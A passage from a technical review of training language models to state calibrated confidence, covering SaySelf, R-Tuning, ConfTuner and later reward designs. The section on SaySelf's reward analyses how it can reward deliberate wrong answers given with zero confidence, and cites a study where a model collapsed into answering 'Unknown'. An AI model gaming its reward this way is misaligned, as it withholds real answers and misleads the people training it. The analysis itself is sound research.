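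They tried this with both a trained predictor of ambiguity and reference labels. People provided the labels for AmbigQA, and a language model provided those for trivia. The table shows the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B.

| Measure and questions | Measure alone | With predicted ambiguity | With reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, trivia | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
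| Mutual information, trivia | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

The predicted labels helped more than the reference labels, which is odd because the predictor was not very accurate. Its AUROC for spotting ambiguous questions was about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on trivia. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability of ambiguity carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the predictor's inputs also included signals missing from the single measure, such as other uncertainty scores, which help to find errors whether or not a question is ambiguous. This would explain the last row, where the reference labels did not help and the predicted ones nearly tripled the score. The gain from the reference labels, 0.03 to 0.05 for semantic entropy, is probably a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

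One of their examples is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two accepted answers, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The system estimated the chance of an error at 73.8% with semantic entropy alone and 0.0% with predicted ambiguity. But the predictor gave this question a 53% chance of being ambiguous, not much more than the 44% it gave to "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", which has only one correct answer.

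## SaySelf: training a model to state and explain its doubt

A confidence figure doesn't tell a user why a model is unsure. If a chatbot is 50% confident that Pac-Man has 256 levels, it may be choosing between two accepted answers, or it may know almost nothing about the game. A sentence of explanation could show which. In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a model to give each answer with a confidence from 1 to 10 and a self-reflective rationale, a short first-person text about what it is unsure of and why. The training requires a lot of sampling, but the finished model needs only one response per question.

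### Labels for teaching doubt

To train a model this way, researchers need example answers with suitable confidence levels, but they can't look those levels up. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 using the same confidence label for all arithmetic questions of a given type, whether easy or hard.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, label each training question separately. The model answers it once, and the researchers add "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. They then fine-tune the model on all of these examples. A second version chooses the labels without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions whose answers have the highest entropy get "I am unsure".

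When tested on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts, three Llama-type models refused 87% to 99% of them after R-Tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models refused only 1% to 35%, even though their prompts said that they could refuse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Tuning has only two levels, "sure" and "unsure", and suggest that a number would be more accurate. Three of these researchers later worked on SaySelf, which uses ten levels of confidence.

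### From 100 responses to a label and a rationale

Xu and colleagues build their training data from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. Their main experiments use Mistral 7B.

1. Mistral answers each of about 90,000 questions 100 times, giving its reasoning each time.
2. Another model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The software groups responses whose embeddings are close.
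3. The researchers discard any question that Mistral never answered correctly. For the others, the size of the group with the correct answer sets the confidence label. If 60 of the 100 responses are in that group, the label is 6.
4. GPT-4 reads one response from each of several groups, along with the size of each group, and writes a rationale.
5. The researchers fine-tune Mistral to produce the correct response, the rationale and the confidence label.

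The prompt for GPT-4 includes the example question "Sky High starred the actress who is married to which actor?" The correct response names Kelly Preston and her husband John Travolta, but only 6% of the sampled responses agree with it, while 33% name Kristen Bell and 17% name Kelly Clarkson. The sample rationale assigns "a high probability" to Bell instead of Preston, and some probability to Clarkson. It also includes the statement "I am confused about her voice acting roles with on-screen appearances."

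GPT-4 has to write as if it were Mistral. The prompt includes which response is correct, but GPT-4 must not reveal this or mention that there were several responses. It must write one to three sentences, using only what Mistral seems to know about the question.

The part of the example about Bell and Clarkson reports the sampled answers fairly well, although 33% is hardly a "high probability". The part about voice acting is a guess about the cause. One response said that Bell voiced a character, but that doesn't show that Mistral mixed up two kinds of role. A model trained on such texts may learn to give plausible guesses about the cause of its doubt along with an accurate list of alternatives.

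Grouping responses by embedding could also cause errors in the labels. Two responses about the cancer drug sotorasib that differ only in whether they say "G12C" or "G12D" would probably have very similar embeddings, whereas the entailment test used for semantic entropy is designed to separate them. If the software merges a wrong answer with the right one, the confidence label is too high. Xu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.94 within groups. They also read three groups and found only minor differences in wording, but that is a very small sample of millions of responses.

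### What the reward encourages

After fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues apply reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and receives a reward for each response. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = 1 − 2(y − c)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = 1 − 2[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]

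Multiplying out the bracket gives c² − 2pc + p, which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Therefore

E[R] = 1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence. It is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.58, while stating 1 gives 0.40. The reward is 1 minus twice the Brier score, so it is a proper scoring rule.

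For comparison, the researchers also tried a simpler reward, which they call naive. It pays c for a right answer and takes away c for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c

This is linear in c, so the best confidence is always 1 when p is above 0.5, which means a model with a 51% chance of being right should claim to be certain. When p is below 0.5, the best confidence is 0.

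SaySelf's reward has a different flaw, which appears when the model's chance of being right can also change. The table gives the expected reward under each rule when the model states the confidence that maximizes that reward.

| Chance of being right | SaySelf's reward | Naive reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

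SaySelf's reward is the same for a wrong answer with zero confidence as for a right answer with full confidence. A model with a 70% chance of answering correctly has an expected reward of 0.58 if it tries to answer and states its confidence honestly, but it could get the full 1.00 by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. The lowest confidence on SaySelf's scale is 1 out of 10, which reduces the reward for nonsense to 0.98. That is still better than an honest attempt unless the model is about 99% sure. The naive reward spoils calibration, but it never gives the model a reason to prefer a wrong answer.

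Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that this can happen in practice. One of their rewards is −(y − c)². SaySelf's reward is twice this plus 1, so both rank responses in the same order. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on four sets of questions with −(y − c)² as the reward, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all of them. With a reward for correctness alone, it answered 66% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Models trained with exploitable rewards sometimes ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

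Mistral did not collapse in this way in the SaySelf experiments, where its average accuracy over six sets of questions was 57% before reinforcement learning and 58% after. Fine-tuning on correct answers may have made it so unlikely to give deliberately bad ones that training never rewarded them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive to give such answers by adding a point for a right answer.

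### Results for Mistral

Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on held-out HotpotQA questions and on five datasets not used in training. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit misconceptions, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning, FEVER contains claims to be checked for truth, and HaluEval and ParaRel test factual knowledge in other formats.

The SaySelf paper compares its method with three that don't train the model: asking for a confidence from 1 to 10, measuring agreement among samples, and asking whether the answer is correct. It also compares it with three that do. One is R-Tuning, another teaches the model to state how often its samples agree, and the third groups the HotpotQA questions and uses each group's accuracy as the label, as Lin and colleagues did for types of arithmetic.

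The table averages the published results over the six collections. The calibration error is the figure that the paper calls ECE.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.53 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Agreement among samples | 0.45 | 0.55 | 56% |
| Asking whether it is correct | 0.46 | 0.57 | 50% |
| R-Tuning | 0.44 | 0.57 | 49% |
| Training on sample agreement | 0.41 | 0.53 | 49% |
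| Training on group accuracy | 0.44 | 0.50 | 56% |
| SaySelf | 0.34 | 0.67 | 58% |

SaySelf had the lowest calibration error and the highest AUROC on all six collections. It also had the highest average accuracy, though other methods were more accurate on some collections.

Some of the competing methods may have scored lower than they should have. Two of them use the original Mistral, yet its accuracy on HotpotQA was 16% when it was asked for a confidence number and 33% when it was asked whether its answer was correct. The prompts must have affected the answers or how the software parsed them. R-Tuning's accuracy on ParaRel was only 14%, while the other two trained alternatives reached 57% and 62%, so something probably went wrong there too.

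Another test used reading questions, including some that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. A model that recognises the limits of its knowledge should be less confident on those.

| Method | Unanswerable | Answerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.670 | 0.765 | 0.095 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.232 | 0.356 | 0.124 |
| Asking whether it is correct | 0.868 | 0.997 | 0.130 |
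| R-Tuning | 0.761 | 0.821 | 0.060 |
| Training on sample agreement | 0.438 | 0.450 | 0.012 |
| Training on group accuracy | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.000 |
| SaySelf | 0.496 | 0.741 | 0.244 |

SaySelf's difference of 0.244 was nearly twice the next largest. But its average confidence on the unanswerable questions was still about 50%, which is far too high.

### A problem with the calibration figures

The usual ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within bins. The formula printed in the SaySelf paper instead averages |y − c|, the gap between outcome and confidence on each answer. This is the Brier score without the squaring, and it rewards overstating confidence.

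A model can therefore score well without any knowledge of its own limits. If it always states a confidence of 0, its error equals its accuracy, and if it always states 1, its error equals its share of wrong answers. The next table applies this arithmetic to SaySelf's published accuracy. The paper did not test constant confidences.

| Questions | SaySelf's published error | Always 0 | Always 1 | SaySelf's AUROC |
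|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.3558 | 0.3585 | 0.6415 | 0.716 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3368 | 0.5353 | 0.4647 | 0.611 |
| StrategyQA | 0.3907 | 0.5956 | 0.4044 | 0.607 |
| FEVER | 0.3704 | 0.5393 | 0.4607 | 0.648 |
| HaluEval | 0.2661 | 0.8425 | 0.1575 | 0.732 |
| ParaRel | 0.3272 | 0.6319 | 0.3681 | 0.682 |

On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, SaySelf's error is only 0.003 lower than that of a model that always states 0 confidence. This comparison is slightly unfair because the scale runs from 1 to 10, and always stating 1 would give an error of 0.387. On HaluEval, a model that always states full confidence would do much better than SaySelf. SaySelf has a clear advantage on TruthfulQA and FEVER.

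The published calibration errors may not follow the printed formula. A version of SaySelf trained without rationales had an accuracy of 0.496 on TruthfulQA, a calibration error of 0.361 and an AUROC of 0.495. Under the formula, an error that low would require the model's confidence to average about 0.27 higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC no better than guessing. The usual ECE could easily produce these numbers, for example if the model stated a confidence of about 0.86 every time.

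Even if the researchers used the usual ECE, the problem with the constants remains. A constant confidence puts all the answers in one bin, so always stating 0 or 1 gives exactly the same errors as in the table, and always stating the model's accuracy gives an error of zero. Under the usual ECE, SaySelf's errors of 0.27 to 0.39 would mean that its stated confidence is badly calibrated. We can infer little about its calibration if those errors came from the printed formula, because a perfectly calibrated model whose answers each have a 70% chance of being right would score 0.42.

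AUROC is better evidence, because any constant confidence scores exactly 0.5. SaySelf's scores of 0.61 to 0.73 show that it learned, at least moderately, to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A constant also could not produce the difference in confidence between answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Tests on newer models

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retrained SaySelf on three newer models and measured the standard ECE. The table shows averages over HotpotQA, primary-school mathematics, trivia, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA.

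| Model | ECE, original | ECE, SaySelf | AUROC, original | AUROC, SaySelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.616 | 0.619 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.522 | 0.574 |

The ECE fell by about 0.03 for each model, and AUROC improved noticeably only for Ministral, a much smaller benefit than Xu and colleagues found. The gain was larger on HotpotQA itself, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.336, but this still left an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

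The test may understate how well SaySelf works. Li, Wu and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and they reused the training set that Xu and colleagues had released with the SaySelf code instead of sampling new answers from each model. If the labels in that set came from Mistral 7B, as in the main experiments, they reflect which questions Mistral could answer, and training Llama on them would teach it to state Mistral's confidence. The labels may have suited Ministral better because it comes from the same company as Mistral 7B, which would be consistent with its larger gain in AUROC.

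Making new labels for each model would require 9 million responses, 100 for each of 90,000 questions. Xu and colleagues also tested SaySelf on a second model, Llama 3 8B. SaySelf again had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on all three collections. On HaluEval, though, its error was 0.243, while always stating full confidence would have given an error of 0.145.

### What each part contributes

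Xu and colleagues also trained versions of SaySelf with one part missing or changed. The averages below cover the same six collections as before.

| Version | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SaySelf | 0.34 | 0.67 | 58% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Without rationales | 0.40 | 0.48 | 52% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 0.43 | 0.58 | 47% |
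| With the naive reward | 0.42 | 0.51 | 60% |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the calibration error, but it raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.67. The largest gain was on HaluEval, from 0.59 to 0.73.

The paper concludes that rationales contribute a lot to calibration. A model that has to list its alternatives may well judge its confidence better, but the AUROC figures are hard to interpret. The version trained on answers and confidence labels, without rationales, scored 0.48, while the version trained on answers alone scored 0.58. If confidence labels are useful, removing them as well should have lowered the score. Perhaps the version trained with labels learned to repeat a few common numbers, or perhaps that training run went badly. Repeating the training several times would help to distinguish these explanations.

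The naive reward had roughly the effect that the derivation predicts. On five of the six collections, the model's calibration error was within about 0.03 of the error it would have had by always stating full confidence, and its AUROC was close to 0.5 on all six. In theory, it should have learned to state low confidence on questions it would probably get wrong, including most of those in HotpotQA. But it had already been fine-tuned on correct answers, so it may have been right more often on its training questions and learned that full confidence usually brings a higher reward.

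This version was also slightly more accurate than the full SaySelf, at 60% compared with 58%. That fits the difference between the two rewards, since only the naive one rewards being right more than being wrong and admitting it, but the gap is too small to prove that the reward caused it.

### Questions the model never got right

Xu and colleagues need a correct response from Mistral to train on, so they discard every question that Mistral failed all 100 times. This removes the clearest examples of ignorance from the fine-tuning data.

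A later experiment shows that such a filter can make a model's stated confidence less useful. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The model was right all ten times on 48% of them and never right on 36%. Cacioli first kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the confidence labels were 95%. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

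When Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions instead, AUROC rose to 0.774. The model learned to state a confidence of either 5% or 95% in nearly every case. Its answers were correct 22% of the time at 5% confidence and 77% of the time at 95%. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, so the training also changed its answers. Cacioli had planned only the filtered version in advance and calls the second result exploratory.

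SaySelf's filter is much looser. It keeps questions such as the one about *Sky High*, where only 6 of 100 responses were correct, so the training data does include low confidence labels. But these labels can be too high. A question that Mistral gets right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing the filter, because it needs only one correct response in 100. Its label is then at least 1 out of 10, which is at least ten times the true rate.

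The fine-tuning data therefore contains no examples of what to say about a question the model cannot answer at all. Reinforcement learning can partly compensate, because it penalizes high confidence in any wrong answer. But the reward applies to the stated confidence and does not depend on whether the rationale is accurate.

### Rating the rationales

To test the rationales, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses to each question, grouped them, and asked GPT-4 to rate, on a scale up to 10, how well the rationale explained the differences between the responses. They used 100 questions from each dataset, favoring those with several different responses. The models in the other methods had not been trained to write rationales, so the researchers told them to give reasons for their confidence.

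| Questions | SaySelf | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| StrategyQA | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| FEVER | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| HaluEval | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| ParaRel | 7.4 | 7.2 |

SaySelf had the highest ratings on every dataset except StrategyQA. The researchers attribute that exception to the dataset's yes-or-no format, which usually leaves only one or two different responses to explain. SaySelf led by only 0.2 points on FEVER and ParaRel.

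GPT-4 wrote the rationales that SaySelf learned to imitate, and then graded the rationales SaySelf produced. GPT-4's prompts for writing and grading include the same example, a rationale about Kristen Bell, which receives a 9 in the grading prompt. A model trained to write like that example has an advantage over models that never saw the format, even if those models' explanations are just as accurate.

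Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B on responses from different large models, then had those models judge the copies against each other. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as judges, each judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own responses was on average 24% higher than the mean of the two judges' win rates for that copy. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, there was almost no bias. The effect was strongest on subjective judgments, and rating an explanation is fairly subjective. A similar bias could account for SaySelf's small leads, though perhaps not for its 1.6-point lead on HotpotQA.

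Xu and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings against human ones. Two doctoral students rated rationales for 200 questions, and the rank correlation between their average rating and GPT-4's was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can distinguish better rationales from worse ones, but weaker evidence that it rates the methods fairly. If all 200 rationales came from SaySelf, GPT-4 could have given each an extra point without lowering the correlation. The students also followed the same instructions as GPT-4. Blind human ratings of each method's rationales would have tested the comparison better.

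The ratings measure whether a rationale matches the spread of sampled answers, which is only one kind of faithfulness. A rationale might list the right alternatives without describing what led the model to its answer. Xu and colleagues raise a similar worry about their training data, because the reasoning Mistral writes may not reflect how it reached its answers.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) found in *SelfReflect* that models can summarise their own uncertainty faithfully if they are shown a sample of their answers. SaySelf's model has to do this without seeing such a sample, which saves computation but makes the task harder.

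A rationale can also describe a model's doubt well and still mislead the reader. One question in the SaySelf paper is when the town that contains the Howard Centre, an English shopping centre, was founded. Mistral's sampled answers put the centre in Letchworth, founded in 1903, in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920, or in Cambridge. In the rationale, Letchworth is rated more likely than Welwyn Garden City, and Cambridge very unlikely. The researchers present this as an accurate summary of the model's uncertainty, but the centre is in Welwyn Garden City.

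## Later ways of training stated confidence

SaySelf required 9 million sampled responses, and its reward could be as high for a wrong answer given with low confidence as for a right answer. Newer methods need far fewer responses or don't reward wrong answers. They are also meant to correct a side effect of current reasoning training, which raises accuracy but leaves models' stated confidence near 100%.

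### When a guess costs nothing

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0. The reward also does not depend on stated confidence, so a model is not penalized for claiming to be 100% sure of a wild guess.

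Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, then tested it on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Its ECE on those six sets rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. Both final ECEs equal the share of questions the model answered wrongly, and its AUROC was 0.50 in both cases, as would be expected if its stated confidence had been close to 100% almost every time.

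Kalai and colleagues argue that public tests create the same incentive. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model can score by guessing but not by abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so guessing can persist even when one stage of training discourages it.

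Their remedy is to state a penalty for mistakes, which can be set for any confidence threshold t. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question.

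| Model | No penalty, alone | No penalty, with safeguard | Stated 1-point penalty, alone | Stated 1-point penalty, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard looks harmful when models are scored on ordinary accuracy, but useful when the score includes the stated penalty. Telling a model about the penalty also changed its behaviour. Without the safeguard, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the researchers deducted points without warning and 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the deduction. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

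This experiment shows that the marking scheme affects which system looks better, but not that developers who switched schemes would produce models that hallucinate less. Users also rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be for them. The retrained Qwen model is more direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards do harm. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the obvious alternative, teaching a model to say "I don't know", may lead it to withhold facts it does know.

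### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues keep the point for a right answer and subtract a Brier penalty. With y for the outcome and c for the stated confidence, as in SaySelf's reward, this gives

R = y − (c − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

E[R] = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is again highest when c = p, where it equals p². A model that states c = p therefore gets an average reward of 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. Under SaySelf's reward, the first two answers would get the same average reward.

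This reward still teaches a model to give an unlikely guess with low stated confidence rather than abstain, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average.

Not every proper scoring rule would work in place of the Brier penalty. The log loss, which is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also proper. But with it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would score 0. The honest answer would score better only if its chance of being right were above about 65%. A larger reward for right answers would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the log loss has no upper limit.

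The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each given with eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer and an analysis of what might be wrong, then stated its confidence. The table compares this method with the right-or-wrong reward alone, and with that reward plus a second model trained only to judge the first model's answers.

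| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward reduced accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, to 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Calibration on that dataset was nearly perfect, but on unfamiliar questions the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

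Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the six other sets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write such an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) set the reward at 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the same reward with the brackets multiplied out. On factual questions, training with it reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed near 35%. A constant confidence of 36%, the trained model's accuracy, would have a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had also learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones. The share of its wrong answers given with a confidence above 70%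 fell from 89% to 4%.

*RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the combined reward by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Marking doubt in the middle of an answer

A confidence score at the end of an answer comes too late to change it. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another version of their model to write the word "uncertain" as a special marker during its reasoning, so that a system can look up the missing fact before the model answers.

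| Outcome | Reward without marker | Reward with marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker therefore raises the expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%, which makes it a yes-or-no statement of confidence with a threshold set by the rewards.

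Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but this gain may be mostly due to format. The original model ended with the required answer line only 59% of the time, while the trained model nearly always did. If responses without that line counted as wrong, accuracy among responses that included it was about 30% before training and 29% after.

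Most research on stated confidence uses short answers, where one number is enough. In long answers, models often fail to mark which facts are doubtful. According to Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning that encourages explicit doubt reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### ConfTuner: training on the confidence token

ConfTuner, which Li and colleagues compared with SaySelf, trains models without reinforcement learning. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every number it might write as its confidence.

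1. The model answers a question once, and the researchers mark the answer right or wrong.
2. At the point where the model would write its confidence, the software reads the probability of each number from 0 to 100 and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. It computes the Brier penalty for each number and averages the penalties using these probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that average.

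If qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, the loss is

L = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose a model would state a confidence of 90% with probability 0.8 and 50% with probability 0.2. If its answer is right, the loss is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.5², or about 0.06. If the answer is wrong, the loss is about 0.70, and training shifts probability towards 50%.

If the model gets 70% of similar questions right, its expected loss is lowest when it always writes 70, even though you can't tell from a single mark that an answer had a 70% chance of being right. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the number closest to the true chance. ConfTuner therefore doesn't need confidence labels or repeated sampling. It worked well with 2,000 questions and one response to each, and training took four minutes, compared with two hours for SaySelf.

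The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA. The figures below are averages of their published results on the four other datasets (trivia, school mathematics, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA).

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, original | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

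The improvement carries over to new kinds of questions, but how well depends on the training data. A version of Llama trained on school mathematics had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.04 for the version trained on HotpotQA. Although the loss applies only to the confidence number, training also changed the answers somewhat, and accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 3 to 6 percentage points.

Llama was also less well calibrated when it had to state its confidence before answering instead of after, with an average ECE over all five sets of 0.18 instead of 0.11. This suggests that having the finished answer helps the model judge how likely that answer is to be correct.

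### Training confidence separately from reasoning

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to train the reasoning first, then keep it fixed while training the stated confidence. The confidence reward can't make answers worse because it can't change them, and this would be true even of a reward like SaySelf's.

The second model that Damani and colleagues used for comparison works this way. After training on mathematics, it judged mathematical answers better than the model trained with the combined reward (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67), but it did worse on other subjects (0.55 compared with 0.60). This approach also requires running two large models. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model may transfer better because it can use what it worked out while solving the problem to judge its answer.

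ReDoubt trains a single model in two stages, first on right answers and then only on confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the combined reward by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. ReDoubt's ECE was lower on eight sets of general questions (0.24 compared with 0.31) but higher on mathematics (0.17 compared with 0.14). The AUROCs differed by at most 0.02 on both. Another method that trains answers and confidence together matched ReDoubt's ECE on general questions, so separating the two stages has no clear advantage.

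Training both together may also interfere less than one might expect. Guo and colleagues found that confidence training left their model's internal activations largely unchanged. They conclude that the model already had a weak internal signal of its reliability, and that training mainly taught it to report that signal. Training with the "uncertain" marker changed the later layers much more.

### The habit of stating high numbers

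Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Stated confidence was high even for wrong answers.

If a model writes a low number 1% of the time, a batch of 32 responses to a question has a 72% chance of containing none. Even when a low number appears, training reinforces it only slightly. Let πᵢ be the probability of writing the number i, uᵢ its expected reward and U the average reward over all numbers. The push that training gives to that number is

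gᵢ = πᵢ (uᵢ − U)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between stating 95% and 30%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. If the model states 30% half the time, the training push towards 30% is 0.11. If it states 30% only 1% of the time, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, although stating 30% reduces the expected penalty by the same amount in both cases.

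ConfTuner's loss has the same gradient, apart from the sign. The loss uses the probability of every number, so rare numbers are never left out by chance, but their probabilities still change slowly during training. This might help explain why Qwen2.5's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.42 after ConfTuner training, though nobody has tested this.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the habit after training with the combined reward. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. They also report that AUROC did not improve during training. This is hard to reconcile with their final results, where average AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

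Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence label halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones are labeled 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average label across all the responses is still 60%. The researchers then pick equal numbers of responses for every label, because 61% of the labels would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%.

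CalibSFT trains the model to state low confidence using its wrong responses, but trains its reasoning using only the right ones. It can therefore use questions the model never solved, which SaySelf had to discard.

The table shows results on the eight sets of general questions for five methods of confidence training, each with and without CalibSFT beforehand. RLCR uses the combined reward. CoCA, DCPO and C3RL also train answers and confidence together.

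| Method | ECE | ECE after CalibSFT | Brier score | Brier score after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| ReDoubt | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| CoCA | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.267 | 0.229 |
| DCPO | 0.324 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 0.217 |
| C3RL | 0.480 | 0.174 | 0.455 | 0.239 |

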